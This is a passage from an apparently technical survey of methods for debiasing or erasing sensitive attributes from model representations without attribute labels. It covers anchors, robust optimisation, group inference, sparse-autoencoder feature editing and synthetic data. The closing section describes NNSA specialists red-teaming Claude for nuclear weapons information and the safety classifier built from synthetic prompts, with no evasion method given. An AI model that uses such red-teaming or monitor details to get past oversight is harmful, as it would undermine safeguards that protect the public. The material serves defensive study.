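For comparison, answering mid-grey for pure red gives an error of 0.25, and answering with a random colour gives 0.33 on average, so the model could no longer reproduce red. The first deletion also destroyed cyan, because cyan is the opposite of red and had settled at the other end of its axis. To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained a second model, with five numbers instead of four, and added penalties that push all colours off the red axis while the labels pull reds back onto it. A concept doesn't have to fit on a single direction. In another experiment, they confined vivid colours to two axes and deleted both, which damaged every hue but spared black, grey and white.

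These clean results come from a very small and orderly dataset of 512 colours on a regular grid, each drawn about 190 times during training. The figure of 0.09% is a share of all these draws, which is how it can be smaller than the 0.2% of the grid that a single colour makes up. Pure red alone would have received about 15 labels. A collection of texts with few repeats may need a larger share.

Fraser and Wielopolski also trained 60 models for each experiment and reported one of the best, chosen for how selectively the intervention damaged red. That choice required knowing how similar every colour is to red, which a developer without labels doesn't know. The choice mattered more for deletion than for suppression. Selectivity (an R² with a maximum of 1) averaged 0.86 for deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.15, while for suppression it averaged 0.95 and hardly varied. They adjusted the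 weights of the loss terms by hand over the course of training and found no fixed weights that worked.

They also did not train a fresh probe on the compressed colours after deletion. They note that deleted inputs may leave a trace, since the encoder could produce unusually small numbers for them before rescaling. They have not tried the method on a language model, where information could bypass the anchored layer through the connections that carry it from one layer to the next. However, some methods for removing hazardous knowledge do train language models to keep that knowledge in chosen weights.

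### What a set of anchors can miss

Suppose a company represents each CV as two numbers and doesn't want them to reveal whether the applicant is an immigrant. The first number records foreign qualifications, and the second records signs of a foreign family background, such as a language spoken at home. The person writing the anchors imagines someone who moved as an adult, and contrasts "She took her degree abroad before moving here" with "She took her degree here". The two anchors differ along the first number, (1, 0), so the company removes that direction.

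| Applicants | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrated as adults | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Immigrated as children | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Born in the country | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The people who came as children are as easy to identify as before. DAFair's penalty would not reflect this, because their CVs are equally similar to both anchors from the start. Sparse Concept Anchoring could fail in the same way if only the adult arrivals had labels. Training would pull the adult arrivals to the chosen axis, but those who came as children might stay where they were and be unaffected by the deletion.

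True labels do not always solve this problem. If 90% of the immigrants came as adults, the average immigrant is at (1.8, 0.2). Removing that direction achieves linear guardedness, but those who came as children keep 99% of their distance from applicants born in the country. A second pair of anchors written for them would remove that distance. Well-chosen anchors can protect a small group better than a coarse label can, if the developer knows the group exists.

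People often seem to choose anchor words carelessly. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 lists of anchor words from 18 influential papers on measuring bias, seven of which had reused lists from earlier work. It compared how strongly six lists of female words were associated with unpleasantness. The lists agreed in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels but differed widely in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography. One list of Black surnames and one list of white surnames both included Harris and Robinson. This pair scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the resulting direction separates two lists, while one pair of female and male lists scored 0.91.

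*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduced these findings. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that the results of four gender bias measures changed with the word pair used, and even between the singular and plural of the same word. She–he and woman–man were among the most stable pairs. All of this work concerns measurement, but an eraser built from the same words would remove the same unreliable direction.

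Using only a few anchors also assumes that the concept is compact. This assumption is less demanding for an attribute with two values, because removing a single well-chosen direction is enough for linear guardedness. Attributes with many values, nonlinear traces and whole bodies of knowledge are less compact. Shao and colleagues interpret the gradual decline of H-SAL's singular values as a sign that information about users is spread over many directions. This information covers a user's whole profile rather than one attribute, but a few anchors would be unlikely to capture all of it.

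DAFair's results on this point are ambiguous. One pair of sentences reduced the gap on biographies from 14.7 to 13.1 points, four pairs reduced it to 12.3, and eight pairs to 12.2. Perhaps gender is compact in these representations and four pairs capture most of it. But the later pairs may also have added little new information, because the ten pairs resemble one another. Nearly all describe successful people and differ only in words such as "he" and "she".

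Whoever picks the anchors also has to know how the concept appears in the data. DAFair's anchors for tweets are descriptions in standard English, such as "a message from a black communicator", but the tweets reveal race largely through dialect. The method works only to the extent that the model associates the descriptions with the dialect. Ethnicity also has no natural opposites, so El Kacemi and colleagues had to contrast minority terms with words like "citizen" and "resident", a construction they call deliberately artificial. Writing a good anchor for weapons knowledge takes the same expertise as labelling a text, and an accurate anchor could itself be secret.

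Iskander and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled validation set to check the result. In the immigration example, such a set would expose the gap only if it included enough people who came as children and if someone had recorded when they arrived.

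## Methods that use no information about the attribute

Even a single anchor sentence requires someone to name the attribute and know how it appears in the data. Other methods use only the inputs, the task labels and the model's behaviour, so a developer could in principle apply them to an attribute nobody has thought of. Most of them aim to reduce disparities between groups rather than remove information from the representation.

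### Training for the worst-served users

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little, so the model can serve that group badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that this can get worse over time. Users whom a model serves badly tend to leave, so the next version trains on less of their data.

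Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data that stay close to the original:

Worst-case loss = max E_Q[loss], over all Q with D(Q ‖ P) ≤ r

Here P is the distribution of the training data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population, a radius r of (1/α − 1)² is large enough for Q to consist of that group alone. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any group, even though nobody has specified the groups. In practice, the developer can choose a threshold η and minimise the average of max(0, loss − η)². This ignores examples with a loss below η and gives the largest losses the most weight.

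A simplified version of an example by Hashimoto and colleagues shows the effect. A model must predict the same number for everyone. The right answer is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the right answer.

| Training objective | Model's answer | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
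| DRO, η = 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| DRO, η = 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.68 |
| DRO, η = 0.9 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.94 |

With the radius for a 10% minority, the best threshold is 1 and the answer is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. This halves the minority's loss but makes the average loss five times as high.

The trade-off was much better in a text autocompletion experiment. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on tweets in African-American and standard American English, then paid 1,000 people to retype tweets with the models' help. For African-American English, DRO raised the median satisfaction score from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for standard American English.

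None of this removes information about the attribute. If the model in the example could tell from its inputs which group a person belongs to, it could answer −1 for the majority and +1 for the minority, and every loss would be zero. This model would minimise the DRO objective, although its answers would depend entirely on the attribute. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) deliberately infers groups without demographic data and trains a separate classifier for each. That suits a speech recogniser that has to handle different accents, but not a lender that wants to keep race out of its decisions. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves call DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have historically suffered discrimination.

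DRO also can't distinguish a minority from errors in the data. Suppose the right answer in the example is −1 for everyone, and the 10% of records with +1 are typing errors. The data are the same, so DRO again gives 0, and everyone's true loss rises from 0 to 1.

Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), from Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tries to reduce this problem. A second network, the adversary, reads each example's input x and task label y and outputs a score f between 0 and 1. The two networks then play against each other:

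min over the model, max over the adversary, of Σ λᵢ × lossᵢ, where λᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / Σ f

If the adversary scores four examples 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first three get a weight of 1.33 and the last a weight of 4. The adversary's scores must follow a pattern in x and y, so it can't pick out individual examples freely. In the experiments it was a linear model, which can find a region where many predictions are wrong but can't find errors scattered at random.

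Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They compared ARL with ordinary training and with a version of DRO tuned for overall AUC, on income (Adult), law school (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS) data. The table gives the lowest AUC of any group and the AUC of the smallest group, with groups defined by race and sex.

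| Dataset and group | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, worst-served | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Adult, smallest | 0.875 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, worst-served | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| LSAC, smallest | 0.824 | 0.729 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, worst-served | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |
| COMPAS, smallest | 0.774 | 0.704 | 0.785 |

ARL clearly helps the smallest group in the income data (Adult). Elsewhere its gains are about a hundredth or less, and on COMPAS the worst-served group does slightly worse than with ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suspect this is because the COMPAS labels are known to be noisy and the groups are harder to find. A linear model could predict a person's race from x and y with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC, though raw accuracy can be high simply because most people belong to one group. We can therefore expect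 ARL to help only when the attribute can be predicted from the other data.

ARL, like DRO, got worse when Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the income data. DRO's performance dropped sharply once the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the group size they had set for it. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) find that even a method designed for noisy labels degrades substantially when the errors are concentrated in minority groups. Their alternative gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set, regardless of their loss. But building the reference set requires a validation sample with correct task labels and known groups.

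### Guessing the groups from the data

If the attribute shapes the data strongly enough, an algorithm may be able to recover the groups, for example by clustering a model's representations, and use them as labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, GEORGE, which clusters the representations of an ordinarily trained model and then trains a new model to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. This approach depends on the attribute being the main division in the data, as gender was in BERT's representations of biographies but not in FastText's.

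Another way is to use a model's mistakes. In Waterbirds, a standard set of test images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. It then gets the exceptions wrong, and its errors point to the minority groups. Let ρ be the share of images where the background matches the bird, and suppose the model's answer follows the background except in a share ε of cases. Garg and colleagues show that the share of minority images among the errors is

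(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 72% of the errors, although they are only 5% of the data. But if the model follows the background only 80% of the time, their share falls to 17%, and most of the errors are ordinary mistakes on majority images. The method therefore needs a heavily biased first model.

Garg and colleagues repeat the split several times and build the result into the final model, which has separate outputs for easy and hard cases. The hard outputs received 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in a set of celebrity photographs, but only 47% of a minority group of skin images. Anyone who sees which output the model used for an example learns something about that example's group. This helps people find where the model fails, but it exposes information about the group instead of erasing it.

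Representation Neutralization for Fairness (RNF), introduced in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), trains a deliberately biased auxiliary model to separate the groups better. The model's loss multiplies the usual gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With q = 0.6, an example with p = 0.9 gets about 2.5 times as much weight as one with p = 0.2, so the model learns mostly from examples it already predicts well. Du and colleagues assume that these examples fit the stereotype. Among people with the favourable outcome, RNF therefore assigns those with confident predictions to the privileged group and the rest to the unprivileged group. It does the reverse for people with the unfavourable outcome.

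RNF then takes pairs of people who have the same task label but belong to different guessed groups, averages their representations, and retrains only the final layers of the original model on these averages. Du and colleagues tested RNF on predicting who uses medical care heavily. They measured disparity as the sum of two gaps between white and non-white people, one in the true positive rate and one in the false positive rate.

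| Groups used for pairing | Combined gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.210 | 86.2% |
| Random | −0.163 | 85.6% |
| Guessed by the biased model | −0.099 | 83.9% |

Random groups gave about two-fifths of the improvement, because a random pair often contains people from both true groups. The guesses gave the rest but reduced accuracy further. The part of the model that produces the representation stays frozen, so a probe could recover race from it as easily as before. The cut-off for a "confident" prediction also came from the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on validation data, and measuring that trade-off requires labels.

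A third method, FLAC, does change the representation. Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023) present it in *FLAC* as working "without the use of attribute labels". It uses a "bias-capturing classifier", a separate model whose internal representation reflects the attribute. FLAC selects pairs of images that appear to share either the task label or the attribute, but not both. It then trains the main model to represent the two images as similar when the bias-capturing classifier represents them as different, and vice versa.

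For a categorical attribute such as gender, however, Sarridis and colleagues train the bias-capturing classifier on a second dataset that has gender labels. FLAC therefore still needs attribute labels, though not in the dataset it debiases. This makes it closer to the methods that use an externally made proxy, and it shares their main risk, that the classifier's errors on the new data follow a pattern. FLAC avoids attribute labels altogether only for attributes like texture, where it trains the bias-capturing classifier on the task itself, with an architecture that sees only small patches of an image and so has to rely on texture.

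### Removing whatever the task does not need

Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, don't guess groups at all. They pull together the representations of all texts with the same task label, so that little room remains for differences of any other kind. The training loss is

Loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖xᵢ − c(yᵢ)‖ + loss for classifying the centres

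where c(y) is the average representation of texts with task label y, updated with each batch of training data. The last term keeps the centres of different classes distinguishable.

If the penalty reached zero, every text with label y would have the representation c(y). X would then depend on Y alone, so it could reveal nothing about Z that the task label doesn't already reveal:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(Y; Z)

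This holds for every attribute at once and against nonlinear probes. Masoudian and colleagues used two-layer probes to test how close training BERT gets to this limit. They first removed explicit signs of the attributes from the texts, which probably explains why gender is much harder to recover from biographies here than in the experiments described earlier. The table shows the probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each group. The adversarial method used true attribute labels.

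| Attribute | No debiasing | Adversarial, with labels | Variance penalty, no labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, biographies | 67.0% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 50% |
| Race, tweets | 93.3% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Gender, tweets | 70.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Age, tweets | 42.4% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 20% |

Accuracy on the main task fell by 0.3 points for biographies and 1.1 points for the tweets labelled with gender and age. It rose by 1.7 points for the tweets labelled with race, where the task was to detect hate speech. This method limits leakage more than any other in this section, although a good deal of information about race remains, since a probe can still predict it with 66.7% accuracy.

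The inequality also shows that even perfect training preserves any association between the task label and the attribute. If 80% of men's CVs and 20% of women's have the management label, someone who knows only the label can guess gender correctly 80% of the time. Training also aims to remove everything in the text apart from the label. A company that uses the representation for a single decision may not mind, but one that wants to share it for other research would find little left in it. A general-purpose language model has no short list of task labels to collapse its representations onto.

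### Letting a person pick the features

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activations into parts that people can often interpret. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

The vᵢ are the directions, the fᵢ measure how strongly each feature is active (most are zero), b is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder doesn't capture. Training the autoencoder requires only unlabelled text. A person then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and judges what the feature represents.

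Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these judgements to correct a biased classifier. Their method, SHIFT, estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answers. A person inspects the features that contribute most and marks those irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT sets them to zero. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the same data to recover lost accuracy.

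To make the test hard, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting would not help because the data contained no female professors or male nurses. The classifier relied on 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

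| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

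Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them with labels, and better for the worst group. Retraining on the biased data did not make the classifier depend on gender again. Marks and colleagues found almost nothing they could interpret when they used individual neurons instead of features, so the result depends on the autoencoder.

The table covers only the classifier's answers, not what a new probe could find in the edited activations. SHIFT removes only features that the classifier was using, so traces of gender elsewhere may survive. The autoencoder's errors, which nobody can inspect, also carried 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. Removing one obvious feature is unlikely to be enough. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that suppressing a single feature throughout an image lowered the classifier's score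 for the correct class by only 0.098 on average, because the evidence was spread over many features.

SHIFT replaces labels for thousands of people with 67 judgements about features. The judge doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem, but must recognise it. Recognising it is easy for features that respond to "she", and harder for features that respond to something only loosely associated with women, such as a type of college.

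Automating the judgement in SHIFT can make labels necessary again. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of SHIFT that chooses features without a person, and reports that these choices agree well with the opinions of humans and language models. But the choice relies on a probe trained on labels to predict the unwanted attribute, as *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains. *Aligned Training* (2026) improved scores on this test by training the autoencoder differently. The improvement suggests that the features separate gender from profession more cleanly, but not that anyone could find the right features without labels.

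Another method uses a language model to choose which components to switch off. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to CLIP, a model that links images and text. It describes each of 4,096 components of the last four layers with a few words, asks GPT-5-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they relate to "background" or "location", and switches off every component rated 3 or more. The method needs no image labels, but someone has to name the concept first.

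### Why the data cannot settle the question

All of these methods make some assumption about the attribute, such as that it divides the data into clusters or that it is easy for a biased model to learn. Two impossibility results show that no algorithm can work without some such assumption.

The first concerns disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each number records one underlying factor. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard normal distribution, and z₁ is the one to remove. Now define

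u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Rotating two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂, by 45 degrees gives two new variables, u₁ and u₂, that are also independent and standard normal. On a scatter plot, both pairs form the same round cloud, so an algorithm can't determine from the data alone which pair underlies it. If the algorithm uses the second pair and deletes u₁, u₂ still has a correlation of 0.71 with z₁.

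Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this holds beyond the normal distribution. For any set of independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution unchanged. The team also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the good models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

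The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible data, but real data may have structure that a method can use. Sparse autoencoders assume that most factors are absent from most texts. If z₁ and z₂ were usually zero, the points would lie mainly along the two axes, and a rotation would be detectable. Sparsity can therefore pick out some directions over others, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them corresponds to the attribute the developer cares about.

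The second result concerns which features a model should rely on. Suppose two hospitals pool their records, which contain two yes-or-no features and a diagnosis. The first feature alone agrees with the diagnosis in 11.25% of records, the second alone in 21.25%, both in 63.75% and neither in 3.75%. Two different histories could have produced these records:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
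| Stable feature | First, agrees with the diagnosis 75% of the time in both hospitals | Second, agrees 85% of the time in both hospitals |
| Unstable feature | Second, agrees 80% of the time in one hospital and 90% in the other | First, agrees 80% of the time in one hospital and 70% in the other |

A model for use in a third hospital should rely on the first feature if the first history is true and on the second feature otherwise. The pooled records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can identify the true history. Knowing which hospital each record came from would make that possible. The probabilities come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which proves that the same ambiguity exists for any pooled data, because another history with different stable features would have produced the same distribution.

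Lin and colleagues then tried several methods on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. EIIL infers the sources of the data from the errors of a biased model, while Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the true sources.

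| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on the first version, a common benchmark, but does far worse than guessing on the second. EIIL assumes the easily learned feature is the one to discard, which happens to be true of the benchmark. AMSAL failed in a similar way when it erased sentiment instead of race.

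Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, needs a small amount of extra information, such as the time or place at which each record was made. It uses this information to divide the data into groups that differ as much as possible in their unstable features, then penalises the model for relying on those features. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features when the extra information meets certain conditions, and fails when it doesn't. The developer therefore has to know enough about where the records came from to judge whether a date or a location meets those conditions.

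## Synthetic examples in place of real records

A developer who doesn't know the gender of real job applicants can write CVs for invented ones. Whoever generates an example decides what it contains and so knows its label, without having to ask a real person about their race or disclose a secret document. But the label records what the example was meant to contain, which may differ from what it does contain or from how the attribute appears in real data.

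### Pairs that differ only in the attribute

A counterfactual pair consists of two texts that are identical except for the guarded attribute:

- "Maria Keane ran a warehouse for six years before she retrained as an accountant."
- "Mark Keane ran a warehouse for six years before he retrained as an accountant."

Suppose a model represents the first text as (2.1, 5.0) and the second as (0.1, 4.8), where the first number mostly reflects gender and the second mostly reflects occupation. The difference is (2.0, 0.2). A second pair, about a nurse, is represented as (1.9, −3.2) and (−0.1, −3.0), which differ by (2.0, −0.2). The average difference is (2.0, 0), so the direction to erase lies along the first coordinate. Occupation cancels out because both people in a pair have the same job.

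Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, move every representation v to a neutral point along this direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. In the example b is 1, so Maria's text moves to (1, 5.0) and Mark's to (1, 4.8). The method also divides each number in the average difference by its standard deviation before scaling. Moving representations to zero instead of the midpoint left some models unable to give a valid answer.

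In one study, researchers computed race and gender directions from short scenarios written by a language model, with names and pronouns varied, and used them to edit models that were screening real CVs. Telling a model not to discriminate worked when the prompt contained little else. When the researchers added a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. On four open models, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

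The directions came from names, but the edit also worked on CVs that revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni network. The models probably turn both cues into the same internal signal. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, though. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but found that their edit carried over poorly from one prompt template to another.

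Treating the two members of a pair alike is a weaker goal than linear guardedness. Suppose more of the real women are nurses, so women's CVs average (2, −1.5) and men's average (0, 1.5). After the edit the averages are (1, −1.5) and (1, 1.5), and a linear probe can still predict gender from occupation. LEACE, fitted to true labels, would equalise the averages but lose some information about occupation. The pairs may suit hiring better, because a recruiter needs to know what applicants have done, but they would not be enough for someone who has to publish the representations without revealing gender. Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions and did not test whether gender could still be recovered from its representations.

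Averaging the differences also assumes that changing the attribute shifts every representation in roughly the same way. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) builds this assumption into an eraser that can also convert a representation into its counterfactual, on the grounds that many concepts in modern language models behave this way. The method can fail badly for a concept that doesn't. For example, if switching to "she" shifted the representation of a surgeon's CV in one direction and a nurse's in the opposite direction, the average difference could be zero even though the two texts in every pair were easy to tell apart.

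### Filling in rare combinations

Generated data can also supply combinations of traits that are rare in the real data. If most of the smiling people in a set of photographs are women, a classifier may use gender as a shortcut for detecting smiles and do badly on smiling men. Adding generated pictures of smiling men would weaken the shortcut.

*Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, presented by Zhang, He and colleagues at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024, describes DiGA, an early method that edits existing photographs. DiGA trains an image generator on the biased photographs and looks for the direction in its internal representation that makes a face smile. Because smiling and gender are associated in the data, this direction also makes the face look more female, by an amount that depends on a setting of the classifier used to find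 it. For example, one setting might give a direction that changes smiling by 1 and gender by 0.2, and another might give one that changes smiling by 1 and gender by 0.5. Subtracting the first direction from the second gives a direction that changes gender by 0.3 and leaves the smile unchanged.

In practice nobody can observe these two numbers directly, so Zhang and colleagues try many ways of combining the two directions on a few images and keep one that a person, or an existing model such as CLIP, judges to leave the smile unchanged. They then shift every photograph by random amounts along the combined direction and train the classifier to represent the different versions alike. They accept that task labels alone cannot guarantee fairness, but argue that the extra information they use is very easy to obtain.

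Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *AIM-Fair* that training DiGA's generative models still requires annotations, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the only labels are for smiling. *AIM-Fair* generates new faces from text prompts, in equal numbers for each combination of smile and gender, and uses them to fine-tune a classifier already trained on real photographs. A model fine-tuned on generated images can learn their artificial look as well as their balance, so Zhao and colleagues compare the model's gradients on real images, synthetic images with a similar bias, and balanced synthetic images. They update only the weights that respond strongly to the change in balance and weakly to the change from real to synthetic.

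| Training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 89.7% | 71.5% |
| Real and synthetic images together | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Synthetic images only | 86.0% | 78.5% |
| Real, then synthetic, updating all weights | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| Real, then synthetic, updating selected weights | 89.0% | 84.2% |

DiGA reached 81.9% for the worst-served group on the same task. Most of AIM-Fair's gain comes from using the two kinds of data one after the other, and choosing which weights to update adds 1.5 points. AIM-Fair updates the number of weights that gave the best fairness, which a developer would need gender labels to measure.

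The prompts mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on images from one plain prompt per group, such as "Portrait face photo of a smiling male", the lowest accuracy for any group was 43.3%, which is worse than guessing. It rose to 72.2% with 50 detailed prompts written by GPT-4, and to 78.5% when they also varied the angle of the head. All of these images had the intended labels, but the plain prompts produced a narrow range of faces, so the classifier learned to recognise smiles only on faces like those.

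### Synthetic images compared with real labels

In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compare training on synthetic images with a method that uses real attribute labels. For the synthetic approach, they trained classifiers on balanced images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and then refitted only the last layer on the real data. The other method, Group DRO, uses a group label for every real image to minimise the loss on the worst-served group. They tested both on the original datasets and on versions in which 99.9% of the images fit the stereotype. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group.

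| Dataset | Version | Ordinary training | Synthetic images | Group DRO, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities (hair colour; gender) | Original | 47.8% | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| | 99.9% | 31.7% | 77.1% | 27.2% |
| Waterbirds (bird; background) | Original | 63.7% | 74.6% | 91.4% |
| | 99.9% | 29.0% | 69.9% | 23.5% |
| UTKFace (gender; age) | Original | 74.3% | 62.0% | 81.6% |
| | 99.9% | 31.0% | 67.8% | 30.5% |

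On the original datasets, real labels do better than synthetic images by 12 to 20 points, and on UTKFace the synthetic images do worse than no remedy. On the extreme versions, the synthetic images do better by 37 to 50 points. Group DRO, which uses the real labels, can only give more weight to images that exist, and in the extreme version of Waterbirds at most about five of the 4,795 images can be exceptions. A developer who knows that a group is almost absent from the data should therefore generate examples of it, even if labels are available.

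On the original datasets, the synthetic images benefited from real group labels, which Basu and colleagues used to discard generated images that looked unlike the real images of their group. They also fine-tuned the image generator on each real group, which raised accuracy on the original celebrity photographs to 84.1% but also requires those labels. Comparisons like these are relevant to whether a company may use real ethnicity data under Article 4a of the EU's AI Act.

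Some generated images had the wrong label. When asked for a waterbird on land, Stable Diffusion often drew water behind the bird, presumably because its training images had the same association. Such an image goes into the "land" group and strengthens the shortcut it was supposed to weaken. Very specific prompts, such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", work better, but whoever writes them has to know which birds are waterbirds.

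A small amount of real data can close part of the gap between generated and real images. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained a disease classifier on balanced synthetic scans and then fine-tuned it on 585 real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.83 on average and 0.52 for the worst-served subgroup. A classifier trained on all 58,499 real scans scored 0.78 and 0.17. When the classifier trained on synthetic and real scans together, with 80 synthetic scans for every real one, the real scans could not correct the generator's errors. The generator also needs scans with demographic labels to learn how to produce scans for a given group, so this approach reduces the need for labelled patients but does not remove it.

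According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), generators of synthetic faces also learn from real photographs, many of them collected from the web without consent. Face-recognition models trained on synthetic faces usually do worst on African faces, whereas those trained on real faces do worst on Asian ones. Replacing the data can therefore change which group the model serves worst, and a developer who checks only for the old disparity may miss the new one.

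Synthetic tabular records raise a different problem, because they can hide a real disparity between groups. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) considers a lender that has one table with loan outcomes, savings and occupations, and another with occupations and race. It estimates how all these facts occur together and generates complete records for testing a model's fairness. Suppose the lender rejects Black nurses more often than white nurses with the same savings. Neither table shows this, because race and loan outcomes never appear in the same table. The method therefore needs an assumption about how race and outcomes are related within an occupation. If they are assumed to be unrelated, the synthetic records will show no disparity among nurses, however large the real one is.

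### A classifier for nuclear secrets

The best-documented use of synthetic examples to work around secrecy is a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of nuclear weapons development. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew which questions would be dangerous but could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the user conversations it held.

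Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had written the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier.

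To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more, some meant to be concerning and others benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at over 300. Anthropic ran the generated prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

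The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If one in a thousand real conversations on nuclear topics were harmful, more than nine in ten of that classifier's flags would be false alarms.

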